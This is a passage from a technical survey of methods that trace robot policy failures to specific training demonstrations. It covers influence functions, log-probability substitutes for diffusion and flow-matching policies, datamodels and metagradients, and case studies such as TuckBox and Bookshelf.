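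The formula also gives every step of the rollout the same share of the blame. Suppose a robot spends 400 steps approaching and lifting a cup, then drops it by opening the gripper too early over the next 10 steps. Demonstration C supported the approach, with an action influence of 0.01 on each of the 400 steps, for a total of 4. Demonstration D supported the early release, with an influence of 0.3 on each of the 10 steps, for a total of 3. C therefore scores −4 and D scores −3, so C ranks as the worse demonstration even though it taught the robot a good approach.

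Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, known as credit assignment. More rollouts reduce it, because the approach also occurs in successful runs, where demonstration C's contributions count in its favour and roughly cancel those that count against it in failed runs. The early release occurs mainly in failed runs, so demonstration D's contributions don't cancel.

An investigator who knows when the run went wrong could add up the action influences for those 10 steps alone, which would put D first. But the investigator would then be doing the credit assignment by choosing the steps, and might choose the wrong ones. The cup could have slipped because of a poor grasp hundreds of steps earlier, and it would then be wrong to blame the demonstrations that supported the release. Some failures may also happen by chance after actions that usually succeed, so blaming those actions could be a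 mistake.

A better way to investigate one incident would be to put the objects back where they were, run the policy many times and score those rollouts. The derivation works for any set of starting conditions, so this would estimate which demonstrations raise or lower the success rate in that situation. The method doesn't work if the policy always fails there, because every return is then −1 and every demonstration's exact performance influence is zero.

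In one of CUPID's diagnostic cases, the scores identified the demonstrations of the failing strategy even though the policy failed in every rollout. This was probably because the robot used that strategy throughout each run, so the demonstrations that most supported its actions were also the ones to remove. When a failure comes from one bad moment in an otherwise sound run, how strongly a demonstration supported the robot's actions is a much less reliable sign that it caused the failure.

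### Substitutes for the probability of an action

Action influence requires the log-probability of an action. This is easy to compute for VLA models that output an action as a series of tokens, because they assign each token a probability and the action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Diffusion policies and flow-matching policies like π0 don't output a log-probability.

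A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and moves it towards an action in steps, following velocities that the network predicts. The probability of the final action depends on how much this movement stretches or squeezes the space of possible actions. *CrossVLA* (2026), a paper on further training of VLA models, describes the exact calculation of this probability as too computationally demanding to be practical.

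The obvious substitute for the log-probability is the training loss with its sign reversed. In flow matching, training mixes an action a with random noise ε and penalises the squared difference between the network's velocity v and the target ε − a. A low loss on an action suggests that the policy is fairly likely to produce it, and the loss gives a bound on the log-probability. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) uses this connection to train policies from rewards without computing likelihoods. *DEFLECT* (2026) uses the same substitute for VLA models, but notes that it isn't the exact log-probability.

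Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, show that the ordinary flow matching loss generally doesn't give the log-probability of an individual output, even for a perfectly trained model. A version of the loss that puts more weight on nearly noise-free inputs does give it in the limit of no noise. In a 32-dimensional test, this weighting reduced the average error in the log-probability from 19.4 to 3.0.

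But influence functions use the slope of the log-probability, which amounts to comparing two almost identical models. Han and colleagues find no general guarantee for such comparisons, even with the special weighting. A substitute can evidently be good enough to improve a policy even when it is useless as a measurement. In one of their 32-dimensional experiments, training with the substitute achieved a reward of 0.91, while its estimates of the change in log-probability were off by an average of 1,383.

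For diffusion policies, Agia and colleagues use the squared size of the predicted noise instead of the loss. If q(s, a) is the average of this quantity over different noise samples and noise levels, which they estimate from 64 random draws, their formula is

action influence ≈ ∇q(s′, a′) · H_q⁻¹ ∇q(s, a)

H_q is the Gauss–Newton matrix built from the gradients of q. Here, q replaces the log-probability for the rollout and the training loss for the demonstration.

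The second of these changes discards the network's error on a training step, which determines whether training on that step pushes a prediction up or down. The gradient of the loss contains this error, but the gradient of q does not. The formula is therefore closer to a measure of whether two steps depend on the network's weights in the same way. It always gives a positive influence to a training step identical to the rollout step, which is sensible because imitating an action should make it more likely. For any other pair, the formula relies on the assumption that the training step supports the rollout action if their gradients point in similar directions and opposes it if they point in opposing directions.

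The evidence for this assumption is empirical. The substitution comes from *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which calls its own design choices theoretically "unjustified" and does not satisfactorily explain why they beat TRAK in tests on image models.

Agia and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs moves when an example is removed. The squared prediction fits this aim better than the loss does. It also takes less compute than the method proposed there, since it needs one gradient per step instead of one for each dimension of the output. But a distance between distributions has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a demonstration made an action more or less likely. Performance influence depends on that direction, because a demonstration that made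 a fatal action less likely deserves credit. The argument therefore supports using q to find influential demonstrations more than to separate the harmful ones from the helpful ones.

With the substitute, influences also need not average to zero over the policy's own rollouts. This may be another reason CUPID produced a usable ranking from failures alone, but it makes those scores harder to interpret as effects on the success rate.

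Xu and colleagues change only the rollout side. For π0 they use f(s′, a′), the average squared size of the predicted velocity, and keep the flow-matching loss for the demonstrations:

action influence = −∇f(s′, a′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Keeping the loss preserves the direction in which each training step pushes the network, but the method then has to assume that an action becomes more likely when the predicted velocity around it grows. Suppose the velocity is a single number and the target for the robot's action is 1. Raising the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its square and brings it closer to the target, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 increases its square and moves it further away. If the network predicts 1.5, training on the action the robot took would therefore lower the squared velocity, and the formula would count that training step as opposing the action.

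Xu and colleagues say one advantage of f is that it needs no expert velocity for the rollout. The loss wouldn't need one either if they computed its target from the action the robot took. Their derivation has the minus sign shown above, but their formulas for computing the scores omit it. Reversing every sign would reverse the ranking, so anyone reimplementing the method should first test it on demonstrations already known to be harmful.

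Even an accurate account of how data change the velocity might not predict the action, because changes at different points along the path from noise to output can cancel. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied this in a face-generating model in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*. They divided the training images into 12 clusters, retrained the model without each cluster using five random seeds, and recorded which cluster's removal changed each generated face most. Adding up each cluster's contribution to the velocity along the whole path identified that cluster 48% of the time, compared with 33% for gradient similarity and 8% for random guessing. The simpler method of choosing the cluster whose average image features were closest to the generated face was right 52% of the time. The study did not test squared velocity. Whether a robot's action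 leads to success or failure also depends on the physics of the task.

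## How do datamodels predict a policy's behaviour from its training set?

A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that takes a list of which examples were in the training set and predicts some measurement of the model trained on them. Researchers fit it by observing what happens when the training set changes, whereas an influence function estimates a demonstration's effect from the gradients of an already trained policy. The basic version of a datamodel treats training as a black box, so it needs neither a Hessian nor the assumption that training reached a minimum. But fitting it takes thousands of training runs.

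### Regression on random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They drew a random half of the training images, trained a network on it and recorded how the network did on a test image. After many repetitions they fitted a regression with one score per training image:

predicted measurement = constant + sum of the scores of the images in the training set

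An image's score is roughly the average difference that including it made across the random halves. Because training on each half also used its own random seed, the datamodel predicts what the training procedure produces on average.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 50,000 small training photographs and 300,000 trained networks. On new random halves of the training set, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the actual measurements, which were averaged over 100 networks per half. The correlation is partly this high because it pools many test images, some of which are easy whatever the training set. A harder test removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full set, leaving training sets quite unlike the random halves. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96.

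Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin by which each network favoured the correct class over the most likely wrong one. Recording only whether the network was right would hide how close it came to the other answer, and least-squares regression handles yes-or-no outcomes poorly. A single robot rollout also ends in yes or no, so a datamodel of a robot's success would need several rollouts of every policy to get a success rate. With so many scores to estimate, the regression can also fit noise, so Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks gave worse predictions than one on 10,000 networks with it.

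A small example shows how the regression works and how it can mislead. Suppose engineers have three groups of demonstrations, A, B and C, and train a policy on each pair. The policies succeed in 60% of rollouts with A and B, 30% with A and C, and 50% with B and C. A linear datamodel without a constant has to satisfy

A + B = 60, A + C = 30, B + C = 50

Adding the three equations and halving the result gives A + B + C = 70. Subtracting each pair's sum from 70 gives scores of 20 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. The datamodel therefore predicts a 70% success rate for a policy trained on all three groups.

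Now suppose the engineers train that policy and it succeeds only 45% of the time. The groups interact, perhaps because C contains a different way of grasping the object that does no harm next to A or B alone but conflicts with the two together. Judging by C's score, removing C would lower the success rate by ten points, but it would actually raise the rate from 45% to 60%. The engineers couldn't have detected this from the first three results, because in this case three scores can fit any three results exactly.

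Refitting with the fourth result lowers the scores to about 16, 36 and 6, so C still looks helpful. If the datamodel has a constant, it fits all four results and gives C a score of −15, which is C's true effect when added to A and B. But the constant is then 50, which implies that a policy trained on nothing would succeed half the time. A linear datamodel can be accurate for nearly complete training sets but not for small ones, or the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to subsets of several sizes, from 10% to 75% of the data, and found that the datamodels fitted at each size predicted some removals better than others.

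Averaging over subsets helps with overdetermination. In the toy policy with demonstrations of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, no single removal prevented the failure. Suppose the engineers keep the three 1s and toss a coin to decide whether to include each 2. The policy succeeds only if both 2s are missing. Including one 2 turns a success into a failure when the other is absent and changes nothing when it is present, so the regression gives each 2 a score of −50 percentage points. The predicted success rate for the full set is then −25%, which is impossible, but the engineers can still identify both harmful demonstrations from the scores.

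### Differentiating through training

Training thousands of large robot policies for this purpose is impractical, but the scores of a linear datamodel can also come from a metagradient, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines as "a gradient taken through the entire training procedure". Each training example has a weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. The trained policy depends on these weights, and so does any smooth measurement of the policy. The metagradient is the slope of that measurement with respect to each weight.

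The calculation works backwards through training, which is a series of updates to the network's parameters. It first computes how the measurement depends on the final parameters. From that, it computes how much each example in the last update's batch affected the measurement, and how the measurement depends on the parameters before that update. It repeats this step for each earlier update until it reaches the start of training. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all updates.

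Suppose the toy policy starts at an output of 0 and trains on 1, 1, 1 and 2 for only two updates, each of which moves it halfway to the mean. The output goes to 0.625 and then to 0.9375. The 2 contributed 0.25 to the first update. The second update halved that contribution to 0.125, and the 2 added another 0.172 directly. The metagradient is the sum of these, 0.297, so removing the 2 should lower the output by about that much. Setting its weight to zero and repeating both updates lowers the output by 0.328. The influence function, which wrongly assumes that training had finished, gives 0.266.

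Both methods estimate the same slope. The influence function takes a shortcut by assuming that training reached a minimum and inverting an approximate Hessian, whereas the metagradient follows the training run that actually took place, including where it stopped. Both still extrapolate in a straight line from a small change in weight to a removal. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found metagradients far more accurate than the usual approximations for image and language models, but less accurate when they removed 20% of the data than when they removed 1%.

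Going backwards through training requires the parameters at every update, and storing them all takes too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save the state of training at a few points and recreate the rest by repeating stretches of training, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, computing a metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Each metagradient scores every training example against one measurement, which suits an investigation of a single failure that any of many recordings might explain.

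Recreating a stretch of training exactly requires fixing the seed and the order of the data. The scores therefore describe how this particular policy would have turned out with different data, not how a newly trained one would. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over several seeds would estimate the effect on newly trained policies, but would take several times as much compute.

Standard training also tends to produce useless metagradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that they were often infinite, and trace this to the trained model's erratic response to small changes in the training setup. Changes such as widening the network and scaling down the final layer helped, usually with little loss of accuracy. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise reports that the validity of the attribution depends on the training recipe. If a robot has already failed and engineers have to retrain its policy with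 a smoother recipe before they can compute the scores, the new policy may not fail in the same way.

### DataMIL and its substitute for rollouts

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of datamodel to robots in order to curate training data. Engineers have a few demonstrations of a new task, called the target demonstrations, and want to know which recordings from a large, older collection to train on.

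The natural measurement is the success rate, but it would require rollouts of every policy. The regression in their experiments used 10,000 policies. With ten rollouts each, an arm like Cowling's would have to run for about 58 days without a break. A metagradient also can't use success rates directly, a problem that CUPID solves with the log-derivative trick. Dass and colleagues avoid rollouts altogether and use

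measurement = −(average behaviour-cloning loss on held-out target demonstrations)

They tested this substitute in MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. For a task in which the arm has to pick up an object and place it with a wall in the way, they used regression to fit one datamodel to success rates from rollouts and another to the held-out loss. They computed a third from metagradients of the held-out loss. They then trained policies on the 10% of recordings that scored highest under each datamodel. Selecting by loss instead of rollouts lowered the success rate slightly, and using metagradients lowered it slightly further. The policies trained on selected data still succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on all the recordings. The comparison between rollouts and loss gave similar results on three more tasks.

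This seems to conflict with Cowling's results, where held-out loss predicted success poorly. But Cowling compared different types of policy, while Dass and colleagues kept the type fixed and varied only the data. Their test was also fairly easy. About three quarters of the recorded steps were exploration by a reinforcement-learning agent that succeeded only 21% of the time on average, and the rest came from scripted experts. A measurement can tell these two sources apart and still be too crude to find the one harmful recording among a hundred competent ones.

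The method has two other adaptations to robot data. The first is to score groups of consecutive steps, because scores for single steps are noisy. The second is for older recordings from different robots, cameras and rooms. A policy trained only on those may do so badly on the target task that its loss there is a poor guide to which recordings helped. In the real-robot experiments, Dass and colleagues therefore added half of the target demonstrations to the training set and measured the loss on the other half.

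### Results in simulation and on real robots

For the main MetaWorld experiment, the older data consisted of 4,000 scripted expert runs across all 50 tasks and a million steps from the reinforcement-learning agent. Each task had five target demonstrations. Dass and colleagues trained each of the 10,000 small networks on a random tenth of the data, fitted the datamodels and kept the top 10% of recordings. Policies trained on these recordings had an average success rate 10% higher than policies trained on those chosen by the best competing method. The competing methods all select recordings that resemble the target demonstrations. Matching on states alone included many of the agent's poor actions, and matching on actions alone included recordings of irrelevant tasks.

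The next experiment used LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, with 4,500 human demonstrations of 90 tasks as the older data and ten longer tasks as targets. The policy was Octo, a publicly available diffusion policy that takes camera images and an instruction. Training it thousands of times would have taken too much compute, so DataMIL used metagradients instead. Averaged over the ten tasks, policies trained on DataMIL's selection succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 27.7% for policies trained on all the data and 21.5% for policies trained on the five target demonstrations alone.

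DataMIL's advantage over similarity-based selection was much smaller. The best similarity-based method averaged 36.4%, and DataMIL came first on only two of the ten tasks. On one task, putting soup and sauce away, DataMIL scored 39.2%, against 50.0% for a method that matches motion in the images. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five training seeds, the difference in averages is smaller than its standard error. The LIBERO results therefore support selecting data, but give little reason to prefer datamodels to a search for similar recordings. All the LIBERO recordings show the same robot from a single camera view, which Dass and colleagues say favours methods based on visual similarity.

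The methods' success rates differ in the real-robot experiments. The older data came from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of recordings from many laboratories and robots that included none of the target tasks. Dass and colleagues kept between 0.5% and 1% of the recordings for each setting and fine-tuned Octo on equal parts of these and the target demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent. "Random" means an equally large random selection, and the similarity column shows the best result from four methods in each row.

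| Setting | Trials | Target data only | Random | Best similarity method | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, ball | 14 | 21.4 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| Franka arm, pouch | 17 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 41.2 | 70.6 |
| Tiago robot, sink | 39 | 33.3 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 64.1 |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 32 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

DataMIL averaged 61.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best single competitor. The individual results are less certain than the gaps suggest. In the pouch task, 70.6% and 41.2% correspond to 12 and 7 successes in 17 trials each, a difference that chance could produce. Every policy also came from a single training seed, and the last row counts partial successes as half. DataMIL's lead in three of the four settings is fairly good evidence that its selection helps on varied data, but it doesn't show by how much.

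The Tiago result is the most interesting because the older data contained no recordings of a Tiago robot. DataMIL selected data from several datasets recorded on other robots. Their images look quite different from the target task, though they also show a robot working at a table from its own viewpoint. Evidently a recording can affect a policy even if it doesn't look like the task to a person. For the pouch task, the older data did include the right type of arm, and all five of the datasets DataMIL selected from most used that arm. Two of the similarity methods took much of their data from other robots, possibly because they gave too much weight to the background.

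The metagradients in these experiments were far from exact because Dass and colleagues differentiated through only the last 100 training updates, out of 2,100 for LIBERO and 5,100 for the real-robot data. Differentiating through the whole run would have taken too much computation. They then added or dropped recordings according to the signs of their scores, trained again, and averaged the scores over 20 or 30 such rounds. The averaging may capture some interactions, since it covers different training sets, but the scores still leave out any effect a recording had early in training. Octo had also already learned from the Open X-Embodiment datasets in its original training, so the scores estimate the effect of training on a recording again, not what Octo would have done had it never seen the recording.

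The computation is still substantial. The MetaWorld regression took the equivalent of 60 to 70 hours on one graphics processor. However, the same 10,000 policies served all 50 tasks, because only the loss on the target demonstrations had to be recalculated. Metagradients took 16 to 20 hours on four processors for LIBERO, and three to four days on four processors of a more powerful type for about 300,000 real-robot recordings.

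### Using datamodel scores to trace a failure

DataMIL was not designed to explain failures, but its results suggest how precisely a datamodel can trace them to the training data. An investigator would like to know which moment in which recording taught the robot its mistake. Training visits each step only a few times, so the effect of any one step is usually too small to measure reliably. Grouping steps reduces the noise but locates the cause less precisely. In LIBERO, segments of 15 steps led to better policies than segments of 30 or whole recordings. In the much larger Open X-Embodiment data, scores for whole recordings were more reliable. With a fixed computing budget, a larger data set requires a coarser explanation. A datamodel of a large collection might identify a suspicious recording, and a person would then have to watch it to find the bad moment.

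The second finding is that the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples usually look alike and often come from the same robot or dataset. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same in photographs, where the images that most hurt a prediction resembled the test image but tended to belong to a different class. The robot equivalent is two recordings of nearly the same scene in which the demonstrator acts differently. One makes the policy more likely to take the right action in that situation and the other makes it less likely, while recordings of unrelated scenes have little effect.

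Searching for recordings that look like the failure will therefore tend to return both helpful and harmful ones, and deleting them all could make the robot worse. The recordings differ in the action, perhaps only slightly. Dass and colleagues concluded this by looking at the images for their real-robot tasks, and they leave open how these small differences change the policy.

A more serious problem for failure tracing is that the held-out loss can miss the cause of a failure. With Cowling's frozen diffusion policies, for example, held-out demonstrations from the same operator would contain the same pause before moving. Training recordings with a pause would help the policy predict it, which would lower the held-out loss. Those recordings would probably get good scores, even though the pauses caused the failure. A datamodel fitted to success rates would not have this problem.

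Dass and colleagues brought the loss closer to what matters in a rollout by counting the steps just before a grasp twice, which improved the selection considerably in LIBERO. This requires knowing in advance where the task is likely to go wrong. After a failure, an investigator often knows this and could weight the corresponding part of the held-out demonstrations in the same way. The extra weight still wouldn't help if the robot had already drifted into a state that none of the demonstrations covered.

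Scoring recordings against only a few target demonstrations also risks overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of this when they used metagradients to choose among 270,679 examples for a language model based on a handful of target samples. In its real-robot experiments, DataMIL ranks up to 300,000 recordings by the loss on 5 to 20 held-out demonstrations. Some recordings may score well because they match quirks of those few runs, such as where the operator happened to place the object. In data curation, this only wastes part of the selection, but someone investigating a failure could blame the wrong recording.

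## Which failures have been traced to demonstrations, and which cannot be?

Researchers have used influence functions to diagnose at least four failures on real robots. Agia and colleagues built two of these cases to test CUPID, and Xu and colleagues report two more for ATHENA, their version of influence functions for the VLA model π0. In each case, the researchers scored the 120 demonstrations in the data set, trained a new policy on the better-scoring ones and ran it on the robot.

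| Task | Demonstrations | Failure | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckBox | 80 slide a bin, 40 pick it up | slides a bin that no longer slides reliably | 0% | 84–88% |
| Bookshelf | background colour correlates with the pulling motion | pulls out a book with another on top, which falls | 44% | 84% |
| Stack Bowls | about 40 start with the left arm, 80 with the right | arms head for different bowls | 56% | 68% |
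| Box Return | tablecloth and distractors correlate with dragging | drags a box into an obstacle | 52% | 74% |

### A bin and a bookshelf

In TuckBox, an arm has to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slide the bin into place. The rest first pick it up and put it down in front of the shelf. For the test, Agia and colleagues changed the distribution of weight in the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The camera couldn't show this change. The policy slid the bin in every rollout because sliding dominated its training data, and it failed every time.

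The sliding demonstrations most strongly supported the robot's actions in these failed rollouts, so they ranked worst. After curation, the retrained policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. This was about as good as when Agia and colleagues chose the data themselves, knowing which strategy each demonstration used.

CUPID ranks demonstrations but doesn't determine how many to remove. In the filtering test, Agia and colleagues removed 66% of the data, almost exactly the share of sliding demonstrations. Even with a perfect ranking, removing only a third would have left 40 demonstrations of each strategy, and the policy might still have slid the bin about half the time. An engineer who didn't know the proportions would have had to try several cutoffs, retraining the policy and running rollouts for each one.

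Two other methods in the same test gave higher scores to consistent, predictable demonstrations. The pick-and-place demonstrations varied more, so these methods rated them lower and removed demonstrations of both kinds. The retrained policies still slid the bin.

In Bookshelf, the arm has to take a book from a shelf. If the book is alone, a horizontal pull works. If another book lies on top, the arm has to pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. The demonstrations covered three situations:

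| Situation | Background | Correct motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| book alone | white | horizontal | 60 |
| another book on top | white | vertical | 20 |
| another book on top | dark | vertical | 40 |

The two motions are equally common overall, but against a white background three quarters of the demonstrations pull horizontally. The test used only the white background, where the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top and succeeded in 11 of 25 rollouts. CUPID identified the horizontal pulls against the white background as harmful. After Agia and colleagues removed half of the data and retrained, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25. That difference is too large to attribute to luck in the rollouts alone, though a lucky training seed could have contributed.

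None of the blamed demonstrations contains a mistake. They include every horizontal pull in the data set, because all the horizontal pulls have a white background, and the robot needs some of them for books that stand alone. The problem was the proportion of horizontal to vertical pulls, so recording more vertical pulls against a white background would probably have helped too.

### Why Demo-SCORE removed the wrong demonstrations

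Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with Demo-SCORE, a method that Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. Demo-SCORE filters demonstrations with a classifier instead of using gradients to connect failures to the training data. Engineers train a policy on all the demonstrations and run several versions of it saved during training. They then train small classifiers to predict, from the robot's state at one moment in a rollout, whether that rollout succeeded. They keep the classifier that does best on rollouts from the last saved version, apply it to every step of every demonstration, and discard those whose average predicted success is too low.

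This works if the states in a bad demonstration resemble the states in failed rollouts. For example, some operators pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for them but often fails when a robot imitates it. Failed rollouts will then contain many of these grasps, so the classifier will give low scores to demonstrations that contain them.

In Bookshelf, the same reasoning leads to the wrong demonstrations. The background was white in every rollout, so the classifier could not learn to associate it with failure. The stacked book was present in only some rollouts, and the robot failed mostly in those, so the classifier appears to have associated the book with failure. It would then give low scores to training demonstrations with a stacked book, which are the ones that show the correct vertical pull. Removing them strengthens the correlation between white backgrounds and horizontal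 pulls.

A stacked book does predict failure, as the classifier found. But to repair the policy, engineers need to know which change to the data would prevent the failure, and the rollouts alone didn't contain that information. CUPID uses the policy's gradients on the training data as well as the rollouts. The robot's mistaken horizontal pulls depended on the network's weights in much the same way as the demonstrated horizontal pulls did, so CUPID traced the failures to those demonstrations.

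This comparison is a little unfair to Demo-SCORE. Agia and colleagues wrote their own version, which classified camera images and learned from 20 rollouts of one saved policy. The original classifies only the robot's readings of its own position, so it can't detect books or backgrounds. The original might have learned that horizontal pulls often fail and scored them lower, which would have been correct here, but nobody seems to have tested this.

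Both versions face a harder limit on TuckBox, because a classifier needs examples of success and failure, and the policy never succeeded. A classifier could fit such rollouts perfectly by predicting failure for every state, but it then wouldn't distinguish one demonstration from another. Using several saved versions of the policy helps only if at least one of them sometimes succeeds.

### Bowls and boxes

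In Stack Bowls, a two-armed robot has to stack the outer bowls on the middle one. The left arm goes first in about a third of the demonstrations, and the right arm goes first in the rest. Both orders work, but the trained policy sometimes mixed them. The two arms then moved towards different bowls at the same time, and the robot hesitated or got stuck.

Removing either group of demonstrations should end the conflict, so it isn't obvious which group is responsible. Suppose, for simplicity, that each arm independently follows the left-first order with probability p, its share of the data. The arms then conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 44% when p is one third. In that case, conflicts become more common if the left-first demonstrations get slightly more weight and rarer if the right-first ones do, so an influence function would attribute the conflicts to the smaller group. If the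 groups were the same size, the arms would conflict half the time, but slightly reweighting either group would have almost no effect because 2p(1 − p) peaks at p = 1/2. Every demonstration would then score about zero, even though removing either group would end the conflicts.

Curation with ATHENA raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Xu and colleagues think it helped by reducing the conflict, but they don't report which order the removed demonstrations used. The number of trials is also unclear. If it was 25, as in their main robot experiments, the robot succeeded 14 times before curation and 17 times after, a difference that chance could easily produce. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to training on this task alone, which didn't teach the policy to handle different arrangements of the bowls.

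Box Return resembles Bookshelf. The robot has to move a box under a shelf by dragging it or, if an obstacle is in the way, lifting it across. The demonstrations fall into three groups in a ratio of about 3:2:1. In the largest, the tablecloth is dark, there are irrelevant objects on the table, and the robot drags the box. In the second, the tablecloth is light, there is an obstacle but no irrelevant objects, and the robot lifts the box. Only the smallest group has both irrelevant objects and an obstacle, and the robot lifts the box in that group too.

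A policy could get most of these demonstrations right by dragging whenever it detects irrelevant objects or a dark tablecloth. At test time, the robot sometimes dragged the box into the obstacle. Curation increased the share of the smallest group, the only one showing that the obstacle matters and the other objects don't, and the success rate rose from 52% to 74%. A 74% rate can't come from 25 trials, but with 50 trials per policy, the rates would mean 26 and 37 successes, which would be fairly good evidence of an improvement.

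### From a ranking to a diagnosis

All four diagnoses concern groups of demonstrations. The two CUPID filtering tests each removed half or more of the data at once, so the results from the retrained policies support attributing the failure to the group but provide little evidence about any one demonstration in it. For example, a sliding demonstration in the middle of the ranking might have made no difference.

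The experimenters also knew what to look for. Agia and colleagues designed both of their data sets around a flaw. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they planned their subgroups, but they describe them and know their approximate proportions. This knowledge makes the tests easier to interpret, because the experimenters can check whether the method found the right group, but it also makes diagnosis look easier than it would be in practice. CUPID outputs a ranked list, and people supplied descriptions such as "sliding" and "horizontal pull with a white background". Agia and colleagues leave the interpretation of influential demonstrations to future work.

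An engineer who watched the 20 worst-ranked TuckBox recordings would probably notice that they all slide the bin. The flaw in Bookshelf would be harder to spot, because each blamed recording shows a competent pull in front of a white wall. The engineer would have to compare how often each motion occurs with each background, and might not think to do so in a data set with dozens of such features.

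No published study seems to have traced a single, naturally occurring robot failure to specific demonstrations and confirmed the result by retraining. The closest case may be Cowling's frozen diffusion policies, because nobody had deliberately planted the idle periods at the start of demonstrations. But Cowling didn't use an attribution method to find them, and they occurred throughout the data set.

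Other recent work on explaining robot failures uses similar vocabulary for a different aim. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), "failure attribution" means that reviewers watch a failed run and assign it to a category, such as failing to place an object. Three reviewers who did not know the robot's configuration matched the original categories for 27 of 30 runs. The category identifies which part of the task went wrong, which could help an investigator choose which steps of the rollout to score.

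In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a policy's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name a feature if it reliably coincides with something recognisable, such as the gripper being near a bowl. If the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl, and the feature for closing is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the diagnosis is that the policy issued the command to close too early, not that it located the bowl incorrectly. For twelve of fourteen features linked to movement in one VLA model, forcing the feature to stay active made the arm move in the expected direction in at least 92% of steps.

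This doesn't show where the early decision came from. But a named feature's activity mostly changes smoothly with the policy's weights, so engineers could apply an influence function to it and estimate which demonstrations make the feature active too soon. This is a narrower question than which demonstrations lower the success rate.

### Policies that replay their training data

There is some evidence that robot policies copy individual demonstrations closely, which might seem to make tracing a failure easy. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration at each of 30 positions. They then measured how closely the policy's output matched its training data with the score

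S = 1 − (distance to the closest training sequence) / (distance between the two closest training sequences)

A score of 1 means that the policy reproduced a training sequence exactly, and 0.5 means that its output lay halfway between two of them. When the cup was between training positions, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the four nearest demonstrations, rather than the mixture one would expect. When the cameras showed a picture of a cat or a dog, it still produced a training sequence, usually the same one or two.

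He et al. argue that this is typical of diffusion policies, which often have over 100 million parameters but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. These policies behave quite differently from the toy policy, which averaged its demonstrations and reached a distance that none of them showed. With a diffusion policy of this kind, an investigator could identify where the movement in a failed rollout came from by finding the nearest training sequence.

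The demonstration that a movement came from isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. When given a picture of a cat, the policy reproduced an action sequence from its training data. If engineers removed that sequence and retrained the policy, it would probably reproduce another, which would also be wrong because no grasp is a correct response to a picture of a cat. He et al. measured how closely the policy's actions resembled the demonstrations, but didn't retrain it without the matching ones. They also used a small data set, with one demonstration per position, and expect larger data sets to allow more generalisation.

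VLA models copy more loosely. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction or the scene for a version of π0.5, a successor to π0, that performs well on its training tasks. When the instruction changed from putting a bowl on a cabinet to putting a plate there, the robot could still grasp the bowl cleanly and put it on the cabinet. In 69% of 381 such tests, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another from the training data or a hybrid. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27% and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second VLA model, GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviours in 73% of its tests.

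When the experimenters moved the target object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so these models were not simply replaying fixed coordinates. In all nine tests where the experimenters swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm reached for whichever object was now near the target's old place. The policy had selected a familiar task and then adjusted the movement to the scene. Such a failure can be matched to the demonstrations of a particular task, but there may be no reason to single out one demonstration.

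### Demonstrations that nobody recorded

Chen, Hou and colleagues trace these failures to demonstrations that all followed a similar path for each instruction. A policy could fit them by associating the instruction with the path, without learning how the correct action depends on the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve this, as going from 25% to 100% of the original data still left success on swapped scenes and changed tasks at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar ones.

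Chen, Hou and colleagues then tested the explanation on a real arm, training two policies on 400 demonstrations each. The first policy's demonstrations all used a single layout, while the second's were spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. They report that when objects were in positions neither policy had trained on, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30 of 40. In familiar positions, each succeeded in at least 37 of 40.

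An attribution method applied to the first policy could rank all 400 demonstrations, and the worst-ranked would probably be the ones that most supported the mistaken reach. But every subset of the 400 lacks the other three layouts, so removing demonstrations would not reveal the problem. CUPID and DataMIL can also score recordings that aren't in the training set, but that would help only if someone had already recorded the other layouts.

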